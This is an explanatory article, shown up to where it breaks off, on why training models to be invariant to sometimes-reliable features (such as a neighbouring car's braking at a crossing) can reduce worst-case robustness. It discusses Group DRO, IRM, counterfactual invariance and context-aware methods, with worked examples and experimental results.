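# Why making a model ignore a sometimes-reliable feature can reduce its robustness

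## What is invariance to a feature, and why is it enforced?

Training a machine-learning model means giving it many inputs with the correct answers (the labels) and adjusting it until its outputs closely match those answers. A feature is any property of the input that the output can depend on, such as the background of a photograph, the colour of a digit, or the speed of the car in the next lane. A model is invariant to a feature if its output stays the same when only that feature changes. Engineers often train for invariance because models have failed by relying on features that were correlated with the right answer in the training data but stopped being so later. This works well for many features. It is less clearly right for a feature that is informative in some situations and misleading in others. For example, the braking of a neighbouring car can reveal a hidden pedestrian at a crossing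 but may mean nothing elsewhere.

The failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the case of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are more of the same. Requests from ordinary users, with colloquial phrasing and sentences of other lengths, are a shift. A model is robust to the extent that its error stays low under such shifts, and a common yardstick is the worst case:

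$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^{e}(f)$$

Here $R^{e}(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ in environment $e$. An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital, a country or a year, with its own statistical relations. Arjovsky concedes that the measure is crude, because one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences in all the others.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can classify nearly all of them correctly by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but is not dependable in deployment. The animal's shape is a core feature, because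 its relation to the answer keeps the same direction everywhere, though that relation may be weak when the animal is distant or the photograph is bad.

The data alone do not determine which features are spurious. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) leave the analyst to judge this for a particular use. For example, letting a film's genre influence a prediction about its reviews may be reasonable for one purpose but not for another.

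### The Waterbirds test

The best-known test of this kind is a dataset that recreates the cow problem with birds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest; the rest have the mismatched background. The smallest of the four groups formed by pairing bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 pictures.

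Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ (a number that grows as the output departs from the label) over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Average accuracy can hide this fault. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures but wrong on every picture in two of the four groups. Researchers therefore use worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures but 60.0% in its worst group.

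Their remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group $g$ instead of the average:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Switching the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training picture perfectly, which leaves the loss close to zero in all groups and no worst group to improve. Group DRO became clearly useful when the researchers also prevented a perfect fit, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. With both methods tuned, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. Average accuracy was lower for Group DRO, at 93.5% against 97.0%. That average weights the groups by their share of the skewed training set, where the background is nearly always right, so a model that relies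 less on the background would be expected to lose some average accuracy.

Results like these, now several years old, are a large part of why people want invariance. Two details of the test affect how far they generalise. First, group DRO penalises the errors that relying on the background tends to cause, but it doesn't require the model to ignore the background. Second, the benchmark favours ignoring the background by design. Sagawa and colleagues chose the link between bird and background themselves, and in the test set they showed each kind of bird on land and water backgrounds equally often, so the background there carries no information about the bird.

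### Four practices that share the name

Saying that a model "ignores" a feature can mean any of four things. Here, $x$ is the input, $z$ is the feature, $y$ is the label and $f$ is the model.

The simplest is to delete the input. If $x_{-z}$ is the input with $z$ left out, the model has the form

$$f(x) = g(x_{-z})$$

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive a simulated car by copying an expert. Earlier researchers had found that the program drove worse when its inputs included its own previous action, so leaving that action out was best in that setting. Deletion works when the feature is a separate input, but nobody can delete sentiment from a product review in the same way. Other parts of an input also often substitute for the deleted part.

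A second practice leaves the input alone and trains the output not to respond to the feature. Veitch and colleagues write $x(z)$ for the input as it would have been had the feature taken the value $z$, all else equal, and require

$$f(x(z)) = f(x(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

This is called counterfactual invariance. It formalises a stress test that practitioners already run, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checking that the predicted sentiment stays the same. It is also used in fairness, where $z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Developers can train for it directly through augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. When they can't produce good altered copies, they can use a penalty to approximate the condition. One version pushes the distribution of outputs to be the same for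 every value of $z$, and another does so separately within each label.

Which of the two penalties is suitable depends on whether the text causes the label (readers vote a review helpful after reading it) or the label causes the text (a reviewer with a star rating in mind writes to explain it). Veitch and colleagues planted a meaningless marker in Amazon reviews by changing the spelling of common words such as "the", then flipped the marker to see whether the predicted score changed. With the suitable penalty, predictions flipped in as few as 1.4% of cases. The best result for the other penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. On another set of reviews, the unsuitable penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature. Even the suitable penalty doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because it constrains distributions of outputs, while counterfactual invariance is a condition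 on each single input.

The same experiments show the benefit of invariance. In one, the model had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and in the training data a positive review went with a "helpful" label only 30% of the time. When that figure rose to 80% in the test data, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models with the suitable penalty held up better as the figure varied, but were slightly less accurate on data that resembled the training set.

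Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, the invariant predictor that does best in training is still the best invariant predictor after the spurious association shifts. However, a predictor that isn't invariant may do better. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, and readers find detail helpful. The amount of detail then depends on sentiment, so a model invariant to sentiment cannot use it, even though detail predicts helpfulness everywhere. This loss disappears when the association between feature and label is purely spurious, which they define as the part of the input unaffected by $z$ being enough to predict the label once $z$ is held fixed.

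The third practice works on the model's internal representation $\Phi(x)$, the list of numbers that a network computes from the input on its way to an answer. The aim is a representation from which the feature cannot be read, that is, one statistically independent of it:

$$\Phi(x) \perp z$$

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) enforces invariance to the source of the data, for instance whether a review is about a film or a book. One classifier predicts the label from the network's representation, and a second predicts the source from the same representation. Training adjusts the representation so that the label classifier does well and the source classifier does badly. This requires only one unusual component, a layer that leaves the signal unchanged on the forward pass and reverses the sign of the gradient on the backward pass.

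A later family of methods, concept erasure, edits the representation of a trained model. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for an edit after which no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the feature, so it tests with those as well.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, enforces something else again. It requires a representation whose relation to the label is the same in every environment:

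$$P^{e}(y \mid \Phi(x) = h) = P^{e'}(y \mid \Phi(x) = h) \quad \text{for all } e, e'$$

IRM requires a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ to be optimal in all training environments at once. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), ERM and IRM both minimise the sum of the errors over the environments, but IRM allows only predictors that also minimise the error in each one. IRM needs data from several environments, kept separate so that the spurious feature's changing relation to the label is visible, but nobody has to identify that feature beforehand. The training objective must also require low error, because a model that uses no features satisfies the invariance condition trivially.

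Arjovsky works through a small example with two numerical features. The label is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and the second feature is $x_2 = \beta y + \text{noise}$, where $\beta$ differs between environments and every noise term has variance 1, as does $x_1$. Let $\beta$ be 10 in one training environment and 20 in another. The best linear predictor from both features has the weights

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2+1} \text{ on } x_1, \qquad \frac{\beta}{\beta^2+1} \text{ on } x_2$$

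With $\beta = 10$, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 0.01 and 0.10, so the predictor relies almost entirely on $x_2$. In an environment where $\beta = -200$, its output is roughly $-20$ times the right answer. The weight for predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone is 1 for every $\beta$, and IRM is designed to find this kind of constancy. Minimising the error of the worse training environment does not help, because under mild conditions that is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the two environments' errors, and both environments favour $x_2$.

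The example also shows how IRM differs from methods that remove information about the environment from the representation. Suppose that the mean of $x_1$ also differs between environments, as the share of cows among the photographs may differ between countries. The value of $x_1$ then carries information about the environment, so a representation with the same distribution in every environment has to discard $x_1$ and loses all power to predict the label. IRM keeps $x_1$ because its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

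### Reliability that varies with context or with environment

Features fall into three kinds by reliability. A core feature is always reliable, at least in the direction of its relationship with the label. Some features are never reliable, like the altered spelling of "the", which was linked to the review score only because experimenters created the link. In principle, making a model invariant to these features loses no useful information. Sometimes-reliable features are informative in some cases and useless or misleading in others.

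Sometimes a feature's reliability varies with the context, meaning the kind of situation an input comes from. Ghosal and colleagues define a feature as non-spurious in a context $c$ if the output of the best robust predictor for that context varies with the feature. The same feature can therefore be spurious in one context and not in another. If the input shows the context, a single function $P(y \mid x)$ already gives the right answer in every context. For example, a camera image that shows the neighbouring car braking usually also shows whether there is a pedestrian crossing ahead.

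In the other case, the feature's reliability varies between environments, and a single input does not show which environment it came from. Suppose the blurred outline of an animal makes a cow twice as likely as a camel, and the animal stands on grass. In a country where 90% of cows and 10% of camels are on grass, the grass multiplies the odds by nine, to 18 to 1 for a cow. In a country where those proportions are reversed, the grass divides the odds by nine, so the same photograph gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for a camel. In symbols, $P^{e}(y \mid x) \neq P^{e'}(y \mid x)$ for the same $x$, so no fixed rule that uses only $x$ can give the right odds in both countries. It can only compromise between them or ignore the background. Doing better requires information beyond the single input, such as the name of the country or a batch of other photographs from it. ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten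 digits, follows this pattern.

The literature does not consistently distinguish "context" from "environment". Arjovsky and colleagues list "contexts" among the things an environment may represent, along with locations and times. The distinction can also be unclear in the data, because a single input sometimes gives some information about which environment it came from. In Arjovsky's numerical example, an input with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -600$ almost certainly comes from an environment where $\beta$ is negative.

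A context-blind rule uses the same features in the same way everywhere, while a context-aware rule changes which features it uses depending on the context. Deleting a feature, training the output not to respond to it, and erasing it from the representation all produce context-blind rules when a developer applies them to a whole dataset, because the feature then has no influence in any context. IRM is less strict in principle, because it can keep a feature in combination with the context if that combination relates to the label in the same way in every environment. The result depends heavily on what the developer defines as an environment. In a simplified linear problem where Ghosal and colleagues treated the contexts as environments, IRM kept only the feature that worked the same way in both contexts.

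## How can ignoring a useful cue make a model less robust?

A model that ignores a feature loses whatever information the feature carried. This helps in contexts where the feature was misleading, but raises the model's error where the feature was the best evidence available. Because researchers usually judge robustness by the worst case, one context of the second kind is enough to make the model less robust than it could have been. Ghosal and colleagues make this argument about sometimes-reliable features in general, with driving as their main example.

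A self-driving car can observe the speed of the car in the next lane. The two cars usually travel at similar speeds because they respond to the same traffic, but copying the other car would be dangerous. If the other car runs a red light, the self-driving car should not follow it. If the other car slows to turn left, a self-driving car going straight has no reason to slow, and braking suddenly risks a rear-end collision. These cases are an argument for making the self-driving car invariant to the other car's speed. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car may be braking for someone the self-driving car cannot see, which is a reason to stop.

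A car therefore fails on the open road if it always uses the neighbour's speed, and at the crossing if it never does. Standard invariance methods can't restrict the cue to the crossing, because they apply one set of features everywhere. Ghosal and colleagues add that the usual way of sorting features makes this worse. If a feature counts as non-spurious whenever the best robust predictor responds to it, the developer has to keep even a feature that helps in only one context. In the extreme case where every feature helps somewhere, there are no features left to exclude, and invariance training becomes ERM again.

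### The hidden pedestrian

Road engineers call the crossing case the "multiple-threat" scenario. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describe a car that stops in one lane to let a pedestrian cross, blocking the view between the pedestrian and a driver in the next lane. In the guidelines' idealised account, the second driver notices the first car braking, assumes that it is yielding to someone, and starts to slow down before the pedestrian comes into view. The guidelines rate the evidence for their analysis at 4 on a scale from 0 (mainly expert judgement) to 6 (mainly empirical data).

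In this scenario, the car that blocks the second driver's view is also the car whose braking gives the warning, so the neighbour's behaviour is most informative when the second driver's own view is poor. The argument against blanket invariance depends on this kind of overlap, which does occur on real roads. Even at a crossing, though, a neighbour that doesn't brake is weak evidence that the crossing is empty, because the National Academies also describe a driver who sees the pedestrian and keeps going.

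Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, worked out how a self-driving car could use such evidence. They treat other drivers as additional sensors. The car starts with a belief $b(s)$ about the state $s$ of its surroundings, for instance whether a pedestrian is behind the neighbouring car, and updates it after seeing the neighbour take action $u$:

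$$b(s \mid u) \propto b(s)\, P(u \mid s)$$

Here $P(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a human driver would take action $u$ if $s$ were the case. Sun and colleagues estimate it by assuming that drivers are exponentially less likely to take an action the larger its penalty in safety, time or comfort, and they learn those penalties from examples of driving.

Suppose the car initially assigns a 5% chance to a hidden pedestrian, and drivers at a crossing brake 19 times as often when a pedestrian is there as when nobody is. Seeing a driver brake moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, which raises the chance to 50%. In a turning lane, drivers brake about equally often with or without a pedestrian ahead, so the ratio is close to 1 and seeing one brake barely changes the car's estimate. The update formula is the same in both places, and only $P(u \mid s)$ depends on the context.

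Other cars' movements can also suggest that it is safe to go. In another example from Sun and colleagues, a car wants to turn right at a junction where parked vehicles block its view of oncoming traffic. Other cars keep turning left across the hidden stretch of road, which suggests that nothing is coming. Sun and colleagues tested their planner only in simulation, on a scenario with a blocked view, so their work shows that a car could use this information but not how much it would help in traffic.

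### The error in the worst context

To state the goal formally, Ghosal and colleagues assume that each example arises in two steps. Nature first draws a context $c$, and then draws the input and label from the distribution that belongs to that context. The training data also contain groups $k$, like the four pairings of bird and background in Waterbirds. A model with parameters $\theta$ is as good as its average loss in the worst combination of the two:

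$$\text{ConErr}_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \max_{k,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

Ordinary Group DRO takes the maximum over groups alone. This maximum can give a very different answer when one context is rare, as a small constructed example shows.

Suppose a car must repeatedly decide whether to stop or go, and each is right half the time. It has two cues, its own view of the road and the neighbour's braking, and each favours either stopping or going. Given the right answer, the cues err independently, and each is as likely to err when the answer is stop as when it is go. On the open road, which makes up 90% of cases, the car's own view is right 95% of the time and the neighbour's braking 50%. At crossings, which make up the other 10%, the car's own view is right 75% of the time and the neighbour's braking 95%.

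| Rule | Open road | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the neighbour | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| Always follow the neighbour | 50% | 95% | 54.5% |
| Follow the neighbour only at crossings | 95% | 95% | 95% |

No rule using these two cues can do better than the one in the last row. On the open road, the neighbour's braking adds no information to the car's own view. When the cues disagree at a crossing, the car's own view favours one answer by 3 to 1, but the neighbour's braking favours the opposite answer by 19 to 1. The car should therefore follow the neighbour.

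Compared with this best rule, ignoring the neighbour lowers accuracy by 2 points on average and by 20 points in the worst context. If crossings made up 1% of cases instead of 10%, the average loss would shrink to 0.2 points, but the loss in the worst context would still be 20 points. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would be unlikely to notice the problem.

Group DRO without context labels has nearly the same weakness. If the groups are "should stop" and "should go", a car that ignores the neighbour is wrong in 7% of each group, because its 25% error at crossings is averaged with its 5% error on the much more common open road. The best possible figure is 5%, so the car looks close to optimal by this measure. Under the objective that separates the contexts, its error is 25%.

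If the car stopped whenever either cue called for it, it would miss fewer stops, only 2.5% of those required on the open road and 1.25% of those required at crossings. But it would also stop needlessly in more than half of the open-road cases where it should go. Its accuracy there would be 72.5%, lower than the 75% it gets at crossings when it ignores the neighbour. The accuracies in the table count both kinds of mistake equally. A designer who considers a missed pedestrian far worse than a needless stop would rate this rule higher, but frequent needless stops would bring back the rear-end collisions that made invariance attractive.

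### The premises

The loss of 20 points depends on the car's own view being weak at crossings, where the neighbour is a good guide. If its own view were right 95% of the time there too, a car that ignored the neighbour would score 95% everywhere and lose nothing. In general, let $A_c$ be the accuracy in context $c$ of the best rule that ignores the feature, and $B_c$ the accuracy of the best rule that may use it. The worst-case loss from ignoring the feature is

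$$\min_c B_c - \min_c A_c$$

Using the feature improves worst-case performance only if it helps in every context where the rule without it does worst. Improving performance in a context that was already easy raises the average but doesn't change the worst case.

Image recognition has a similar conflict when the object is hard to see. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 170 models on each of two sets of pictures in which they had pasted objects onto backgrounds. They then tested the models on clear objects with randomly chosen backgrounds, and on distorted objects with their usual backgrounds. Models that did better on the first test tended to do worse on the second, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 for the two sets. The standard Waterbirds test does not deliberately include pictures like those in the second test, which is one reason ignoring the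 background looks so clearly right on Waterbirds.

The second premise is that the model can recognise the context. If the car cannot tell a crossing from the open road, it has to use a context-blind rule and cannot be right 95% of the time in both contexts. Even then, it could improve on the 75% worst case of ignoring the neighbour by choosing at random, following its own view 69% of the time and the neighbour the other 31%. It would then be right 81.2% of the time in both contexts, which is the best worst case any context-blind rule can achieve. Few engineers would build such a car, because average accuracy would fall from 93% to 81.2%. But the calculation shows that dropping a feature is not necessarily the safest response to uncertainty about the context.

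The argument also assumes that a feature's reliability within each context stays the same after deployment. Ghosal and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to extrapolate to new contexts. If drivers in another city often brake at crossings for reasons unrelated to pedestrians, the 95% figure no longer applies. Following the neighbour at crossings still helps as long as the neighbour is right more often than the car's own view. In the example, the neighbour's reliability could fall to 75% before ignoring it became the better policy.

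### A mathematical model with two contexts

Ghosal and colleagues compare several training methods in a simplified problem where they can calculate the accuracies exactly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has three features. In the original each feature is a list of numbers, but only one direction in each list matters, so single numbers are enough to show how the problem works:

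$$x_1 = \mu y + \text{noise of size } \sigma \quad \text{in both contexts}$$

$$x_2 = \begin{cases} \mu y + \text{noise of size } \sqrt{\gamma}\,\sigma & \text{in context 1} \\ -\mu y + \text{noise of size } \sigma/\sqrt{\gamma} & \text{in context 2} \end{cases}$$

$$x_3 = \begin{cases} \mu + \text{noise of size } \eta & \text{in context 1} \\ -\mu + \text{noise of size } \eta & \text{in context 2} \end{cases}$$

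All the noise is Gaussian, and its size is its standard deviation. The first feature is a core feature, equally informative in both contexts. The second is sometimes reliable: because the constant $\gamma$ is well below 1, it is a cleaner signal than the first feature in context 1, but in context 2 it is noisy and points the wrong way.

The third feature carries no information about the label and only identifies the context, as the sight of a crossing does for the car. Turney described such features long before this work in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, calling a feature "contextual" if it is irrelevant to the answer on its own but relevant in combination with others.

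A linear rule computes the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and predicts the label from its sign. It gains nothing from $x_3$, because a linear rule can only add a multiple of $x_3$ to the score, and what is needed is to switch $x_2$ on or off. Write $r = \mu/\sigma$ for the ratio of the mean to the noise in the first feature, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A lemma in the appendix then gives the accuracy of any linear rule:

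$$\text{context 1: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,(w_1 + w_2)}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \gamma w_2^2}}\right) \qquad \text{context 2: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,(w_1 - w_2)}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2/\gamma}}\right)$$

The numerator measures how far the average score lies on the correct side of zero, and the denominator measures how much the score varies. Context 2 has a minus sign because the second feature reverses direction there.

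Let $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. An invariant rule uses only the first feature, so $w_2 = 0$, and both expressions reduce to $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%.

ERM's solution depends on how common each context is. As the share of context 1 approaches 100%, the theorem assumes ERM's solution is the linear rule with the fewest errors in that context. This rule weights each feature by its mean divided by the variance of its noise, which gives $x_2$ four times the weight of $x_1$. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4$, accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5})$, or 98.7%, in context 1 and $\Phi(-3/\sqrt{65})$, or 35.5%, in context 2, which is worse than guessing. The rule still has a higher average accuracy than the invariant one when context 1 makes up more than about 77% of cases, so training that rewards average performance can favor it.

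A selective rule uses both features in context 1, where it gets 98.7%, and only the first feature in context 2, where it gets 84.1%. The table shows these results next to the general expressions.

| Rule | Methods that arrive at it | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | IRM, conDRO | $\Phi(r)$ = 84.1% | $\Phi(r)$ = 84.1% |
| Best linear rule for context 1 | ERM, when context 1 dominates | $\Phi\big(r\sqrt{1+1/\gamma}\big)$ = 98.7% | $\Phi\big(-r(1-\gamma)/\sqrt{\gamma^2+1/\gamma}\big)$ = 35.5% |
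| Both features in context 1, first feature in context 2 | ENP, if it always recognises the context | $\Phi\big(r\sqrt{1+1/\gamma}\big)$ = 98.7% | $\Phi(r)$ = 84.1% |
| Separate rule for each context | ICC, if it always recognises the context | $\Phi\big(r\sqrt{1+1/\gamma}\big)$ = 98.7% | $\Phi\big(r\sqrt{1+\gamma}\big)$ = 86.8% |

Ghosal and colleagues propose Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), which first predicts which features to trust for an input and then uses only those. Their conDRO also gives Group DRO the context labels. ICC (independent classifier per context) trains a separate model on each context. The IRM entry describes perfect invariance rather than the result of a training run, because the analysis restricts IRM to rules that use the first feature.

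The table gives $\Phi(r)$ for ENP in context 2, but the theorem printed by Ghosal and colleagues contains an expression equivalent to $\Phi\big(r/\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^3}\big)$, which would be about 55% here. This looks like a mistake, because their proof removes the second feature's contribution to the average score in that context but leaves its noise in the denominator. ENP's mask sets the feature to zero there, which removes both. The printed expression would also fall towards 50% as $\gamma$ gets smaller, which is hard to reconcile with their description of ENP as almost optimal. The theorem also multiplies ENP's accuracy by the probability that it identifies the context correctly, which the table takes to be 1.

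### What the theorem implies about invariance

In this model, the invariant rule has the best worst-case accuracy of any linear rule that doesn't use the context. Giving the second feature a positive weight lowers accuracy in context 2 below 84.1%, and a negative weight does the same in context 1. conDRO, which minimises the loss of the worse context, therefore learns the same rule as IRM even though it has the context labels. A developer who had to use one linear rule in every context would be right to discard the feature.

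Using the feature selectively raises accuracy in context 1 by 14.6 points, but worst-case accuracy stays at 84.1% because accuracy in context 2 doesn't change. If context 1 makes up 90% of the cases, average accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.3%. The driving example had the opposite pattern, with a small loss on average and a large one in the worst context, because its core feature is weak where the other cue is good. In the Gaussian model, the core feature is equally strong in both contexts. The theorem therefore shows that invariance can greatly reduce accuracy, but without the first premise it does not show the loss of robustness seen in the driving example.

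Training a separate rule for each context raises the worst case a little, from 84.1% to 86.8%. In context 2 the second feature tends to point the wrong way, so a rule can get some information from it by reversing it. This gain disappears as $\gamma$ approaches zero and the feature becomes pure noise in that context.

The first premise holds again if the noise in the first feature is twice as large in context 1 and everything else stays the same. The invariant rule is then 69.1% accurate in context 1 and 84.1% accurate in context 2. The selective rule gets 98.0% and 84.1%, so ignoring the second feature lowers worst-case accuracy by 15 points.

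The invariant rule is then no longer the best even among context-blind rules. A linear rule that gives the second feature about 0.27 times the weight of the first gets 73.8% in both contexts. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that an image classifier should rely mainly on the object but give the background a small weight, so that the background can determine the label when the object is ambiguous.

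### Training with context labels

A linear rule is severely limited because it cannot use a feature in some contexts and ignore it in others, as a neural network can. With unlimited data, conDRO's objective would lead a sufficiently flexible network to the selective rule, because it is exactly the worst-case error over groups and contexts. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless report similar failures in simulations with small neural networks, and they give two reasons to expect problems when data are limited.

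The first is overfitting. conDRO splits each training group by context, so the driving example would have four groups. These groups are smaller than in ordinary Group DRO, so a large network can memorise the few examples in the rare ones, as happened on Waterbirds.

The second reason is that learning the selective rule is circular. A network can learn that the neighbour's braking matters at crossings only if it already treats crossings differently from other roads. But the training signal gives it no reason to treat them differently except that the braking matters there. conDRO uses the context labels only to compute each group's loss, so the labels don't indicate which features to use in which context. The circularity makes the selective rule harder to find, but not impossible, and how much harder will depend on how visibly the contexts differ.

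Some methods try to break spurious correlations by collecting more data where a model is uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues tested one such method on a task where a feature's reliability varied with the context, and it failed too. They hypothesize that a model has difficulty estimating its uncertainty well when the examples aren't labeled with their context.

ICC avoids the circularity by training a separate classifier for each context. For each new input, it predicts the context and then applies the matching classifier. With unlimited data, it is the most accurate method in the theorem, but it uses limited data inefficiently. The first feature has the same relation to the label in both contexts, yet the classifier for context 2 learns that relation only from context 2 examples. If there are $n$ training examples and a share $p_c$ of them come from context 1, the classifier for context 2 has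 about $n(1-p_c)$ examples to learn from.

Ghosal and colleagues derive upper bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data in context 2. The bound for ICC is larger than the one for ENP, which trains a single model on all the examples, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_c}}$$

This is roughly 3 when context 1 accounts for 90% of the data and 10 when it accounts for 99%. The comparison assumes that ENP has correct information about which features to trust. It also compares only upper bounds, so it gives a reason to expect ICC to do worse in rare contexts but does not prove that it will.

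## What do controlled experiments show?

Ghosal and colleagues tested their argument on a simulated control task, recorded traffic and photographs of birds. Only the control task compares a model that never uses the feature with one that can always use it and one that uses it selectively, and the selective model clearly performed best. The other two experiments are less direct because neither includes a model that strictly ignores the feature. Separate research on image backgrounds partly addresses this, and suggests that ignoring the background lowers average performance only slightly when most objects are easy to see.

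### Copying the previous action

The control task comes from earlier research on imitation learning, in which making a model ignore a feature improved its performance. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can fit the training data by braking only when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the network brakes. If the dashboard is removed from the images, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

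The previous action is a similar cue. A driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, so repeating an expert's last action is a good way to predict the next one. Once the network is in control, however, the last action is its own, and the network tends to repeat its mistakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

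de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Networks with and without this input predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When the networks took control, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had the lower prediction error but earned less reward.

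De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from another group's experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, with a wide spread in both figures. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that such histories contain valuable information for driving as well as misleading cues, but their remedy was to find one set of inputs to use in every situation. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets, and kept the one that gave the best results.

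### MountainCar with a noisy speedometer

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out of a valley. The network receives the car's position and velocity. Ghosal and colleagues added random noise to the velocity in some states, with a standard deviation equal to the car's top speed in the usual version of the task. The right action at a given position depends on whether the car is moving up or down the slope. Where noise hides the direction, the previous action helps indicate it, because the expert usually pushes in the direction of travel. In other states, the velocity is accurate, and the previous action mainly encourages the network to copy it.

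Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the results are averages over ten independent runs. A higher return (total reward) means the car got out sooner. A car that never gets out scores −200.

| Method | Use of the previous action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation without the previous action | Never | −170.4 ± 9.7 |
| Standard imitation with the previous action | Available everywhere | −194.0 ± 4.6 |
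| Policy execution intervention, the remedy from 2019 | One fixed choice for all states | −188.3 ± 7.2 |
| Targeted exploration, which collects expert data in uncertain states | Available everywhere | −195.2 ± 4.2 |
| conDRO, with context labels on all the data | Available everywhere | −188.3 ± 4.3 |
| ENP, with annotations on 10% of the data | Only where a first model predicts that it helps | −139.5 ± 13.6 |

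The network that never received the previous action beat the one that always did by about 24 points, so the lesson from 2019 still holds if those are the only two options. ENP beat the network without the previous action by another 31 points, more than the two reported spreads combined. This is the clearest experimental support for the argument, because a network that never receives the previous action is necessarily invariant to it.

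ENP's score is also close to the −137 that de Haan and colleagues reached on MountainCar without the noise. The two experiments used different demonstrations, but the comparison suggests that selective use recovered most of the performance lost to the noise.

The poor result for policy execution intervention shows a limit of keeping only the causes of the expert's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues added the noise to the demonstrations after recording them, so the expert had acted on the true velocity. The expert's previous action did not cause its next action, but it was evidence of the true velocity, which did. They found that the method often discarded the previous action even though it was useful in the noisy states. De Haan and colleagues had argued that a policy must rely only on the true causes to be as robust as possible, but this works only if the learner can observe those causes.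 A neighbouring car's braking at a crossing is also useful as evidence of a cause the learner may not observe.

More cautious methods for removing inputs can have the same weakness. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an observation that influences the expert. That guarantee would not stop the method from removing the previous action in Noisy MountainCar, because that action did not influence the expert.

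conDRO did little better than standard imitation with the previous action, although it had the correct context for every training example. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that the training objective was a poor match for the task, since the lowest imitation error in the worst group need not produce the highest return. ENP, for its part, had an easy context to recognise. Its first model predicted the useful inputs with 100% accuracy on validation data, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly ENP's advantage would shrink if that model made mistakes.

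### Irrelevant vehicles in recorded traffic

The traffic experiment used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings from real roads. The task was to predict the recording vehicle's path from its past movement and that of the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians (called agents). In an earlier project, human annotators had watched some of the scenes from the vehicle's point of view and selected the agents that mattered to its driver. Ghosal and colleagues treated each agent as a feature and every agent the annotators had not selected as spurious.

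The prediction model, MultiPath++, proposes several future paths. The score is the average distance between the true path and the closest of six proposals:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,6\}} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \left\lVert p_j - \hat{p}_j^{(i)} \right\rVert$$

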